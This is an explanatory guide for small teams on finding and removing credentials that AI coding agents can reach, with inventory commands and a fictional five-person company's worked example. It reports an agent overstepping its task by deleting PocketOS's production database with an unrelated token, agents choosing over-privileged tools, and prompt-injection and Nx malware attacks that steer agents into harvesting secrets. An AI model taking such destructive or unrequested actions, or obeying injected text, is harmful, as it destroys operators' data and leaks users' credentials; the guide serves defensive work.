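# Removing credentials an AI agent does not need: a method for small software teams

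## Why an agent can use credentials that its task does not need

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by running commands and calling tools, choosing its own steps. The kind software developers know best is the coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which reads a codebase, edits files and runs tests. On a developer's machine or server, such an agent can usually use every password, key and token it finds, although most tasks need few of them. Computer scientists have worked on the problem of excess access since the 1970s, and their standard answer is to remove any access the job does not require.

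Suppose a developer starts a coding agent in a terminal and asks it to fix a failing test. The task needs the source code and the command that runs the tests. The agent also gets access that nobody chose to grant, because it runs under the developer's account. *Your coding agent has your keys*, a post on a personal blog, lists what a local agent's process inherits: the developer's user ID, file permissions, environment and, usually, network access. If the home folder holds an SSH key for the production server, the agent can read it. If an environment variable (a named value that the shell passes to each program it starts) contains the database password, the agent can read that too. If the cloud provider's command-line tool is still logged in, the agent can use it to run commands as the developer.

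A credential is anything that proves the right to act on a system, such as a password, an API key, an access token, an SSH key or a logged-in session. A reachable credential is one that the agent could read or use from where it runs, whether or not anyone meant it to. Teams tend to undercount reachable credentials. *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, a post on the blog of the software vendor Permit.io, attributes this to teams thinking only of what they passed to the agent in environment variables and forgetting the logged-in command-line tools, open browser sessions and tool servers.

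A tool server is a program that gives an agent access to an outside service, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for how agents find and call tools. Many tool servers hold their own credential, so the agent can do whatever the server's tools allow, even if it never sees that credential. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) therefore defines an agent's authority as everything the agent can bring about directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach.

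Credentials also differ in how much they allow. A permission is one kind of action on one resource, such as deleting a database, and a credential's scope is all the permissions and resources it covers. Parkinson and colleagues describe a common example, the classic personal access token that the code-hosting service GitHub issues. If the token has the broad "repo" setting, GitHub's tool server gives an agent roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on all of the user's repositories. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

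The token also works when no task is running, and it may still work next month. Access that stays valid between tasks is called standing access. If a developer logs in to the cloud provider for one deployment and never logs out, every later agent session can use that login.

### Least privilege, and why people rarely got it by the task

The principle of least privilege rules out such excess. In its classic statement, from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Six national cyber agencies now recommend the principle for AI agents in joint guidance. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that, under this principle, an extra right granted to an agent for one action should end when the action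 does.

Saltzer and Schroeder's rule applies to each individual job, but almost nobody applied it to human staff one task at a time. Someone would have had to work out what each task needed, change the settings before the person began and change them back afterwards, many times a day for every employee. Organisations instead gave each employee all the access their role might ever require, and the employee kept it. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, describes this as a compromise that organisations made because limiting people's access task by task was infeasible, and argues that they have since applied it to agents without the same excuse.

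The compromise left a lot of unused access in place. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that run on GitHub) in which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. They add that the excess persists because its holders never use most of it. An unused permission causes no noticeable trouble, so nobody has a reason to remove it.

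It is easier to match access to each task for an agent than for a person. People often receive tasks in conversation, whereas an agent's task arrives as written text before the work starts, so a person or a program can read it and judge what access it needs. Noyan tested this on invented tasks for a fictional company with six departments, weighting each permission by its risk. Compared with an agent that held every permission, limits by department removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Adding a program that predicted the needs of each task raised the figure to 84.4%, but the program withheld at least one necessary permission in about a fifth of the 100 test tasks. The percentages will not transfer to a real company, because the tasks were synthetic and the results come from one independent researcher. The size of the difference is still a reason to consider setting permissions by task as well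 as by department.

Agents also make the rule harder to follow, because one agent does many unrelated things. A conventional phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs once. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must comment on issue 745 in GitLab, another code-hosting service. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else in GitLab. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. *SkillScope* (2026) makes the same point about agent skills, which are add-on instructions and code, with the example that sending a report to an outside address can be legitimate in one task and over-privileged in the next.

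Developers often give an agent a wide set of tools and credentials when they first set it up. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that they are tempted to do this because an agent is useful when it can improvise. A team of five has nobody to adjust an agent's access before every prompt, but it can get much of the benefit of narrower access without doing so. For example, an agent that fixes unit tests doesn't need the production database password this week and won't need it next week.

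### Three ways an unneeded credential does harm

Even without an attacker, an agent may use an unneeded credential by mistake, or may overreach while trying to finish its task. For example, if the test database refuses its login, it might search the disk for another password and run its clean-up command against the live system. In a real case at the company PocketOS, an agent deleted data using access it held. Laboratory evidence also suggests that agents often use more privilege than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which 6 of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a less privileged one would have been enough. The scenarios were constructed, and choosing an over-privileged tool is not in itself an accident, but the results do mean that a team shouldn't count on an agent to leave a powerful credential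 alone.

Someone else may also steer the agent into using the credential through prompt injection. This is text in material the agent reads, such as a web page, a bug report or a code comment, that makes it follow someone else's instructions. Zhang and colleagues compare the weakness to an older one in computers that store programs and data in the same memory, which can end up running data as a program. They add that language models blur the line between the two further, because text from any source can direct what a model does. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has to follow some of the text it finds, such as a tool's documentation, to do its task. A blanket ban on following outside text would therefore not work.

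Security researchers named the underlying problem the "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells an essentially true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's operators let a compiler, a program that translates source code, write to files in a system directory because it recorded statistics about its use there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

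The user had borrowed the compiler's authority by giving it a file name. Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found none of them good. A check for the billing file's name would miss the other sensitive files in the directory, and a check for the directory would block legitimate requests. The compiler's code had been correct until the operators added the licence. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy" because it acted on authority from both the user and the operators and could not state which authority it was using for which file. He proposed replacing the licence for the whole directory with direct access to the one statistics file, in a form that both identified the file and authorised writing to it.

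*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by the code-scanning vendor Semgrep, applies Hardy's story to agents. A coding agent is in much the same position as the compiler, because it carries the developer's authority and takes in text from strangers. It is easier to misuse, since a stranger can give it whole instructions, while Tymshare's user could supply only a file name. Parkinson and colleagues recount a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The attack worked only because the agent had access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented it. Christodorescu and colleagues studied 11 attacks on real products and list a breach of least privilege among the causes of several,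 including a leak of secrets from the coding agent Devin.

Credentials can also be stolen, and the thief may have no interest in the agent. An outsider who gets into the machine, or finds a key in a configuration file that someone uploaded by accident, can use the credential from anywhere. 1Password, which sells password and credential software, cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which abuse of credentials appeared in 39% of cases, more than any other action Verizon tracked. That figure covers breaches in general, so it reflects the danger of leaving credentials exposed rather than a danger specific to agents. Developers add to that danger when they paste keys into an agent's settings or leave tokens on a server so that the agent can work overnight.

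Removing the credential helps in each of these situations, and the team doesn't have to know which one it is facing. A mistaken agent cannot do damage with the credential. An injected instruction to read the private repositories fails because GitHub refuses the request. An intruder finds an empty file. Noyan argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however it reasons and however skilled it is at evading oversight.

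Most other safeguards depend on someone or something making the right judgement every time. A developer can tell the agent to stay away from production, and its maker can train it to refuse. Christodorescu and colleagues object that such training gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and that if a check is right 99% of the time, attackers can look for the 1% of cases it gets wrong. A developer can instead approve each action by hand, but approval soon becomes a habit. According to Parkinson and colleagues, one vendor found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Some of those approvals were surely right, but a person who approves requests that often is a weak safeguard against the rare one that should be rejected.

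Deleting a key from a laptop does not disable copies on a server or in a thief's hands. To disable those, someone must revoke the key, which makes it invalid at the service that issued it. Removal also does not protect the credentials an agent keeps. If an agent needs write access to a repository, an injected instruction can still make it misuse that access.

### How common the problem is

1Password commissioned an online survey of 1,000 full-time employees at US firms with at least 250 staff, conducted between 26 May and 3 June 2026 (Atwell, 2026, *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*). Half of the respondents worked in IT or security and half in development or engineering. Among the developers, 40% said that they grant agents standing access to systems or credentials, which the survey called persistent access and defined as access that nobody revokes when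 the task is complete. Agents had accessed unapproved data at 41% of organisations, and across the types of data in the survey they could access roughly twice as much as their employers allowed.

Respondents also reported the harms described above. Among the developers, 47% said that an agent of theirs had taken an unintended action after following instructions embedded in a web page, document, email or tool output. One head of IT operations described an agent that pulled data from the wrong system because its access was too broad, causing errors in the company's reports that took a while to trace. Among developers who use agents, 33% said their employer had suffered a breach or security incident through over-privileged non-human identities. That category includes all kinds of API keys and service accounts, so an unknown share of those incidents did not involve agents.

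There are good reasons to treat these numbers with caution. 1Password sells tools for managing credentials, and Atwell ends by recommending the kind of access control it offers. The figures are recollections and impressions, not measurements. Atwell concedes that nobody can offer more than a best guess about which systems agents are accessing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they reach twice what they should. Help Net Security is an independent outlet, but *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* draws on the same 1,000 answers, so it does not confirm the findings.

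The survey's results may also not apply to small teams, because it covered large firms. A company of five has fewer systems and fewer forgotten accounts, but each of its developers may well hold the administrator's password to everything, and there is no security department to notice when an agent obtains it. The survey doesn't show which difference matters more, and its percentages are no substitute for a small team's own count. It does suggest that leaving an agent's access switched on is common, even at firms that employ people to prevent it.

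A team without security staff can apply least privilege to its agents in five steps:

1. List every credential the agent can reach.
2. Find out what damage each one could do.
3. Decide which credentials the agent's tasks need.
4. Remove, narrow or replace the rest.
5. Check that the access is gone, and keep the list current.

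## Listing every credential the agent can reach

Each list covers one agent, on one machine or in one container, under one user account. If any of these changes, the agent may be able to reach different credentials. So three developers who each run a coding agent on their own laptop need three lists, and an agent on the build server needs a fourth. A team short of time should start with the laptop of whoever administers the servers, because it usually holds the most powerful credentials.

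The list changes if the agent runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. In a Docker sandbox, the agent can read the project folder but not the home folder, so the developer's SSH keys and cloud settings come off the list. A password in a file inside the project folder stays on it. Docker can also keep a credential outside the sandbox and add it to the agent's requests as they leave. That credential belongs on the list too, because the agent can still use it.

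Pinbrook, a five-person company invented for this example, sells booking software to small hotels. Its lead developer runs one coding agent on her laptop, under her everyday account. She lists each credential the agent can reach once, even if several copies exist, and lists two keys for the same service separately.

The search should never display a secret value, because terminal output can end up in a log, a screenshot or an agent's saved session. If the agent runs the search, the value may also leave the laptop. Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, warns that an agent can include secrets it has read in its prompts to the model provider. The developer should therefore type the commands below herself, in an ordinary terminal. They work on macOS and Linux.

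### Environment variables and project files

The search starts with environment variables because the agent inherits them without opening any file. In the terminal where the agent normally starts, `awk 'BEGIN { for (n in ENVIRON) print n }'` prints the name of every variable without its value. Some names, such as `OPENAI_API_KEY`, clearly refer to credentials. Others, such as `DATABASE_URL`, are less obvious but often contain a password within a longer address. Many variables come from shell profiles, the files that run whenever a terminal opens, such as `.zshrc` and `.bashrc` in the home folder. `grep -noE 'export +[A-Za-z_][A-Za-z0-9_]*' ~/.zshrc` prints the line number and name of each variable the file exports.

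The security company Wiz demonstrated the risk, according to GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed secrets. A malicious configuration file launched a program on a developer's machine, and the program used the live AWS credentials in its environment to identify their account and role.

The next place to check is the project folder. Developers often keep a project's settings in a file called `.env`, and `find . -name '.env*'` lists all such files, including forgotten variants like `.env.production.old`. The command `cut -s -d= -f1 .env` shows only the names of the settings by printing the text before the first equals sign on each line. It is unsafe for a file that contains a private key spread over several lines, because a line of the key can end in an equals sign, and the command would then print that part of the key. Anthropic's documentation gives example settings that forbid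 Claude Code to read `.env` files. These files still belong on the list, because the rule may not stop a script that the agent runs from opening them.

The search has to go beyond the current project, because the agent can usually reach files outside it. GitGuardian also suggests checking old notes, scripts and Makefiles (files of build commands). In the PocketOS case, the agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task, and someone had created that token to manage domains.

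Agents also write credentials to disk. If a developer approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder, as GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains. The security company Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file in public GitHub repositories, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. About 1% of them (1,122) held a real secret, including 379 database passwords and 43 SSH logins.

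Anthropic's settings reference shows that Claude Code has other settings files for the user (`~/.claude/settings.json`) and for the whole project (`.claude/settings.json`). Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro also found secrets in chat transcripts, agents' memory files and deployment notes. No simple command can separate credentials' names from their values in free text like this, so the developer has to open these files in a text editor, with screen sharing off.

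### Settings, keys and saved logins in the home folder

Command-line tools for cloud services keep their credentials in the home folder. Amazon's tool uses `~/.aws`, Google's uses `~/.config/gcloud` and Microsoft's uses `~/.azure`. For Amazon, `aws configure list-profiles` prints the name of each profile (a saved set of login settings), and `aws sts get-caller-identity --profile NAME` shows the account and user for that profile. For Google, `gcloud auth list` prints the logged-in accounts. For Microsoft, `az account list --output table` prints the subscriptions available to the login.

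Container and package tools store credentials in their own files. Docker records its logins in `~/.docker/config.json`, with either the password or a pointer to the keychain. Credentials for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, are in `~/.kube/config`, and `kubectl config get-contexts` lists the clusters by name. The JavaScript package manager npm keeps its token in `~/.npmrc`, where the `cut` command above also works. Python's upload tool reads its credentials from `~/.pypirc`.

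The search should also cover container images, because a build can copy a settings file into the image along with the code. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found 613 secrets in images shared publicly on Docker Hub. One token for the web-services company Cloudflare appeared in 559 versions of the same image.

For SSH, `ls ~/.ssh` shows the key files, and `~/.ssh/config` usually names the servers they give access to. A passphrase protects a key file on disk, but many developers unlock their keys once and leave them in ssh-agent, a background program unrelated to AI. Other programs running under the same account can then usually log in with those keys without a passphrase. The command `ssh-add -l` lists the keys ssh-agent currently holds, with a fingerprint for each (a short code that identifies the key without revealing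 it).

Other tools save a login after the developer signs in once. For GitHub's command-line tool, `gh auth status` shows the accounts and their scopes but hides the token. `gh auth token` is unsuitable for this search because it prints the token in full. For Git, `git config --get-all credential.helper` shows which program stores passwords. If the output is `store`, the passwords are in plain text in `~/.git-credentials`.

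Many of these tools store their logins in the operating system's keychain. On a Mac, the Keychain Access app lists the entries by name without revealing the passwords. The system may prompt the user before it releases an entry to an unfamiliar program, but a tool can usually read back a login that it saved, so an agent that can run the tool can reach the login. If a password manager has a command-line tool, an agent may also be able to read the whole vault while it is unlocked.

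### Tool servers and browser sessions

According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps its tool-server settings in two files. `~/.claude.json` contains the servers a user has added for herself, along with her Anthropic login session, and `.mcp.json` in the project folder contains the servers shared with the project. Claude Code also keeps the five most recent backups of its configuration files, so a token can remain in a backup after someone deletes it from the current file. Other agents use different files, whose locations are given in their documentation.

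The command `jq '.mcpServers | map_values((.env // {}) | keys)' .mcp.json` prints each server's name and the names of its environment variables. It requires jq, a small program for reading JSON files. Some servers' tokens are in a command, header or URL instead, and the developer has to open the file in an editor to find them. If she approved a connection through a web page, the file may not contain a token, but she can look for the connection in the agent's menu of connected services.

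These files often contain working credentials. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets exposed in MCP configuration files, and 14% of them were PostgreSQL connection strings. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google's threat researchers say criminals who harvest credentials have begun searching the configuration files of AI development tools.

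A tool server can also give an agent access to credentials that the server doesn't hold. Pinbrook's agent has a tool server for Slack, and people paste passwords into chat when something breaks. Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure* (2026), which covers GitGuardian's annual study, names Slack, Jira and Confluence as places where such credentials turn up. The Slack token goes on Pinbrook's list, with a note that it may give access to old messages. Anyone who searches those messages for passwords should do so in Slack, not through the agent.

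A logged-in browser session counts as a credential if the agent can operate the browser with the developer's own profile, or can read and decrypt that profile's files. The simplest check is to open each dashboard the team uses for hosting, domains, payments, cloud services and email, and note which ones open without a password. The team doesn't need to export any cookies. Pinbrook's lead developer opens these dashboards only on another computer, so she has no browser sessions to add to her list.

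### Cloud machines, build systems and old commits

A server rented from a cloud provider may have a credential that appears in no file. The customer can attach a role to the server, and programs on the server can then request a temporary credential for that role from a fixed internal address. Containers on the server can often do the same. The provider's console shows which role, if any, the server has. On an AWS server without saved profiles, `aws sts get-caller-identity` also prints the role's name without printing a key.

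Build systems such as GitHub Actions store secrets for the automated jobs they run. `gh secret list` prints the names of a GitHub repository's secrets without the values. Secrets that belong to the whole organisation or to one deployment environment have separate lists. An agent on a laptop can't read the values from GitHub, but if its GitHub token can change build workflows, it can often alter a job that receives those secrets, so they count as reachable.

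In August 2025 attackers stole a package-publishing token this way from Nx, a widely used tool for building software. Strumpflohner gives the maintainers' account in *S1ngularity*. A flaw in a workflow that checked the titles of proposed changes let an outsider run commands. Those commands obtained a GitHub token with write access, because the repository still had GitHub's old default of read and write permission for every workflow. The attackers used that token to start the publishing workflow with their own script, which took the publishing token. GitHub made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023 but did not change existing ones, so the owner of an older repository should check its Actions settings.

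Some teams run the agent inside a build job. Microsoft (2026) found that the GitHub Action for Claude Code, which runs the agent this way, could expose a workflow's secrets when the agent processed untrusted text on GitHub. An agent in a build job needs a separate credential list, starting with the secrets the job receives.

The last place to check is old commits. Git keeps every committed version of a file, so a password deleted from the current version remains in earlier ones. The command `git log --all --diff-filter=D --name-only --format='%h %ad'` lists deleted files with the commit and date. It won't show passwords removed from files that still exist, so the team needs a scanner to find those.

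Keys in old commits often still work. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* reports that GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue* reports that Truffle Security, another scanning company, found 543,699 working credentials in a public collection of code from GitHub, exposed for a median of over two years. GitHub blocks many secrets before they enter a public repository, but by default it lets through database logins, Google keys and private keys, so a team that has never had a warning from GitHub can't assume that its commit history is free of credentials.

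### Searching by hand, with a scanner and with the agent

A search by hand covers saved logins, keys in ssh-agent and the roles of cloud machines, where there may be no secret in any file. But people look only in places they know about, so they will probably miss a two-year-old script four folders down. GitGuardian's *AI Agent Security* reports 15 times as many valid secrets on laptops as in git repositories. The page advertises the company's products, so the exact ratio deserves little trust, but the figure is a reason to search the whole laptop.

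A secret scanner reads files and commits in bulk. According to IBM's *Guide to secret scanning*, it matches known patterns (an AWS access key has AKIA followed by 16 capital letters or digits), measures how random a string looks, and searches for keywords that suggest a secret. The open-source scanner gitleaks searches a repository's whole history with `gitleaks git -v --redact .`, where `--redact` hides the values. GitGuardian's command-line scanner, ggshield, detects more than 400 types of secret. Before running any scanner, the team should check whether it displays values, sends file contents to its maker, or tries out the credentials it finds.

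Scanners raise false alarms, and GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* gives random identifiers as an example. Missed secrets are a bigger problem for an inventory. Of the 1,122 Claude Code settings files in which Apiiro found secrets, gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog, another popular scanner, flagged 643, iTnews reports. Neither scanner flagged 215 of the files, or 19%. Apiiro's explanation, according to Cybernews, is that a password typed into a database command looks like any other word, with no company prefix and no long random string. Scanners are therefore weak at finding production database passwords, which are among the credentials a team most needs to find. They also can't report a login stored in the keychain or a role assigned to a cloud machine.

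The agent can help with the search too, because it runs with the access in question and can follow a hint from one file to another. Help Net Security describes a 2026 GitGuardian test in which researchers planted nine credentials in configuration files, old commits and side branches of a simulated GitHub repository. They then ran an agent built on ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing a system's defences, without giving it a secret scanner. In some runs they asked it to find exposed secrets, and in others they asked it only to assess the repository's security. In every run where the agent investigated, it started searching within 6 to 13 seconds and found eight of the nine credentials.

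One of those eight was an AWS key that a developer had removed in the next commit. The agent recovered it with ordinary tools by reading the commit log and old versions of files. GitGuardian sells protection against this kind of search. Its simulated repository had no keychain or saved logins, so the result is weak evidence of what an agent would find on a whole laptop. It does suggest that an agent can search a repository well but still miss something.

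An agent may also decline to search. The malicious Nx packages that attackers published with their stolen token instructed any Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q command-line agent they found on a victim's machine to list files likely to hold secrets. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), a copy of GitHub's advisory, says that the packages also scanned the file system, collected credentials and posted them to repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. GitGuardian (2025) examined the stolen data and found that only 95 of the 366 systems where the malware tried to use an agent produced the list. Its analysis suggests that many agents refused, and some replied that the request looked like credential harvesting.

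Those refusals helped the victims, but an agent may also refuse a developer's honest request. The stolen data contained 2,349 different secrets, about half of which still worked when GitGuardian checked. The malware also scanned for secrets by itself, so the total does not measure how many the agents found. Two days after the packages appeared, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, exposing another 82,901 secrets. A credential in a private repository therefore belongs on the list even if no outsider can see it today.

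If a developer asks the agent to list the credentials it can reach, she should request only names and locations, tell it to use commands that omit values, and approve each command herself. The agent may still open a file and read a password. If a value appears in the session, the team should treat that credential as exposed.

A small team can use all three methods in an afternoon or so. The team should search by hand first, because that covers places scanners can't, and then run a scanner on the project folders and their history. It should ask the agent last, without showing it the list so far, so that the agent's answer is a separate check.

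### Checking against each service's own list

After searching the machine, the team should also check the services that issue credentials, because most of them show which keys exist. To recall which services it uses, the team can look through its bank statements and password manager. GitHub's account settings show personal access tokens, authorised apps and SSH keys, and each repository's settings show its deploy keys. AWS shows every user's access keys and when each was last used. For npm, `npm token list` shows the account's access tokens. Payment and model providers usually have a page that lists API keys but shows only the last few characters of each.

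A database administrator can list every user who may log in. On the production server, `ssh-keygen -lf ~/.ssh/authorized_keys` prints a fingerprint for every key that can log in to the current account, and the developer can compare these with the output of `ssh-add -l` on her laptop. For AWS, she can compare access key IDs, which are not secret. For other services, she can match keys by label and creation date.

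Some keys won't match anything the machine search found. Such a key may be on a colleague's laptop or a server, where the agent can't reach it, or the search may have missed it. Recent use is a reason to look again. At Pinbrook, the payment provider's page showed a live key, missing from the list, that someone had used the week before. The lead developer had overlooked a copy in a second project folder. If nobody knows where a key is, it stays on the list with its location marked as unknown.

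The services' lists have gaps too. If five people share one database login, the database shows a single user. Some services don't show when a key was last used, and none can show how many copies of it exist. So these lists can reveal credentials that the machine search missed, but they can't replace that search.

### The record to keep

A spreadsheet with one row per credential is enough. The example in the table is the entry for Pinbrook's hosting token, and its details are invented.

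| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A label that everyone on the team will recognise | Hosting token for domain changes |
| Location | Every place where the agent can reach it | `~/projects/old-scripts/move-domains.sh` |
| Issuer | The service that can revoke it | Hosting provider |
| Owner | The person who answers for it | Lead developer |
| Purpose | The job it was made for | Moving customers' domains |
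| Expiry | The date on which it stops working | None |
| Last use | The date the issuer shows, or "unknown" | Eight months ago |

The record must never contain the secret values, or it becomes one more place to steal credentials from. Even without them, it shows where the credentials are, much like the list of files that the Nx attackers wanted from their victims' agents. The team should keep it somewhere the agent can't read, such as a shared document that the laptop isn't logged in to.

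Roy Katmor, who runs the identity-security company Orchid, proposes a longer record in Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026). Besides the agent's owner, purpose and credentials, he would list the tools it can reach, the authority it has in practice and what it does while running. His example is an agent connected to HR, payroll and ticketing systems. For a team of five with one coding agent, the shorter record is a realistic start.

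Pinbrook's search produced 12 credentials, again all invented.

| | Credential | Where the agent can reach it | How Pinbrook found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model-provider key | Environment variable from `.zshrc` | By hand |
| 2 | GitHub token for all repositories, including build workflows | Login saved by GitHub's command-line tool | By hand |
| 3 | SSH key to the production server | `~/.ssh`, and unlocked in ssh-agent | By hand |
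| 4 | AWS administrator key | `~/.aws/credentials` | By hand |
| 5 | Production database login | Approved command in `.claude/settings.local.json` | By hand |
| 6 | Staging database login | `.env` in the main project | By hand |
| 7 | Hosting token made for domain changes | Old script in another folder | By asking the agent |
| 8 | Package-publishing token | `~/.npmrc`, with a copy among the build secrets | By hand |
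| 9 | Live payment key | `.env.production` in a second project | From the payment provider's list |
| 10 | Test payment key | `.env` in the main project | By hand |
| 11 | Slack token | Tool-server configuration | By hand |
| 12 | Old AWS key that can read customer backups | Git history of the main project | With a scanner |

Pinbrook tries out changes on the staging database in row 6, which is a copy of the live system. A developer deleted the key in row 12 from the project's current files long ago and assumed nothing more needed to be done, but AWS still lists the key as active.

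## Finding out what damage each credential could do

A credential's name usually records why someone created it. Pinbrook's lead developer calls row 7 of her list the "hosting token for domain changes", and has used it only for that. But when a request arrives with the token, the hosting provider checks only the token's permissions, not its name, and those permissions may include deleting the server. In April 2026 an agent used another company's domain token to delete that company's production database.

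### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, gave the fullest account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post he published on X the next day.

The company was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. During a routine task in the staging environment, the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the disk space where a hosted database keeps its data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required a token for Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains. He writes that he would never have stored it if he had known it could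 also delete volumes.

The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request for the volume that held the production database, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. Railway stored the volume's backups with it, so the same request deleted those too. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own earlier action is weak evidence of what caused that action. The deletion request is better evidence, because Crane and Railway both published it, and it shows that a token made for domains could delete a production volume.

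The next morning, a Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

In his post, he places the deletion on a Friday, the day after an announcement that Railway made on 23 April, which makes it 24 April 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page has the same date.

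Crane wrote his post before the data was recovered, and press reports such as Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* repeated its statement that three months of reservations were gone. On 27 April he wrote that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was safe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), which describes the restoration as apparently complete. Railway's statement, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the customer has all its data again. Railway keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Crane hadn't known he could count on the off-site copies, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

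Crane and Railway also disagree about whether he could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab answers that narrower types existed, and that this token covered the whole account, the widest scope, because the token creation page didn't make the choice obvious.

Railway is right about resources and environments. In January 2026, three months before the deletion, its *Public API Reference* already described a project token that works in only one environment of one project. Long before that, pascal asked about such tokens on Railway's forum, in *API key with restricted scope?*, and learned that they could call the same API.

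Crane is right about operations, since the documentation mentions no token that can edit domains but not delete volumes. Railway's *Public API*, a later version of the same page, still distinguishes the tokens that users create in the dashboard only by the resources they cover. A project token for staging would have protected the production database. But if the domains belonged to the live service, PocketOS would have needed a project token for production, which might also have allowed the deletion.

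### Reading the permissions from the issuer

Railway had a record of the PocketOS token's real scope. Most issuers have a page or command that shows what a credential allows, and the team should check it before relying on anyone's memory.

| Credential | Where to read its permissions | What people often miss |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub command-line login | `gh auth status` | The `workflow` scope, which allows changes to build workflows |
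| AWS key | The user's permissions page in the AWS console | Permissions that the user gets from a group |
| PostgreSQL login | `\du`, `\dp` and `\dt` in the `psql` program | A table's owner can delete it without any separate permission |
| SSH key | `sudo -l` on the server, for commands the account can run as administrator | The key allows everything that the account can do |
| Slack token | The permissions page of the Slack app | Access to old messages as well as new ones |
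| Publishing token | The token page on the package registry's website | Whether it covers one package or all of them |
| Payment key | The provider's API key page | Whether it is a full key or a restricted one |

The developer may not know which user an old AWS key belongs to. The command `aws iam get-access-key-last-used --access-key-id ID` needs only the key's ID, and it prints the user's name and the date the key was last used. AWS also has a policy simulator, which checks whether a user's permissions allow an action without running the action.

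Some issuers let a developer identify a token with a harmless request. Railway's `me` query returns the user's name and email address, and Railway states that it works only with account tokens, so a token that returns a name is an account token and has the widest scope Railway offers. The `projectToken` query identifies a project token and returns the one project and environment it covers. The developer has to read the whole reply, because Railway sends status code 200 (success) even when it refuses a request, and puts the refusal in a list of errors.

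The `analyze` command of the secret scanner TruffleHog takes a key for a service such as GitHub, Slack or Stripe, queries that service and prints what the key can do. This is faster than reading several permission pages, but the command uses the live credential to make its requests and supports only some services. As with the search in the previous step, the developer should run it herself and not through the agent.

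Nobody should test for a dangerous permission by trying to use it. If the issuer doesn't show what a key allows, the team should assume the key can do everything its owner can. This is true of a Railway account token, according to Railway's documentation.

Pinbrook's lead developer looks up her hosting token and finds that it covers the whole account, so it can delete the production server as well as change domains.

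### The worst action, and whether the team could undo it

Next to each credential, the developer writes the worst thing it permits, in one sentence with a verb, such as "delete the production server's disk" or "copy every guest's booking". To find it, she goes through what the credential can delete, read, change, spend and publish. She ignores whether the agent would do it. The PocketOS agent had a task in staging and rules against destructive commands, so Crane would have reached the wrong answer by guessing how it would behave.

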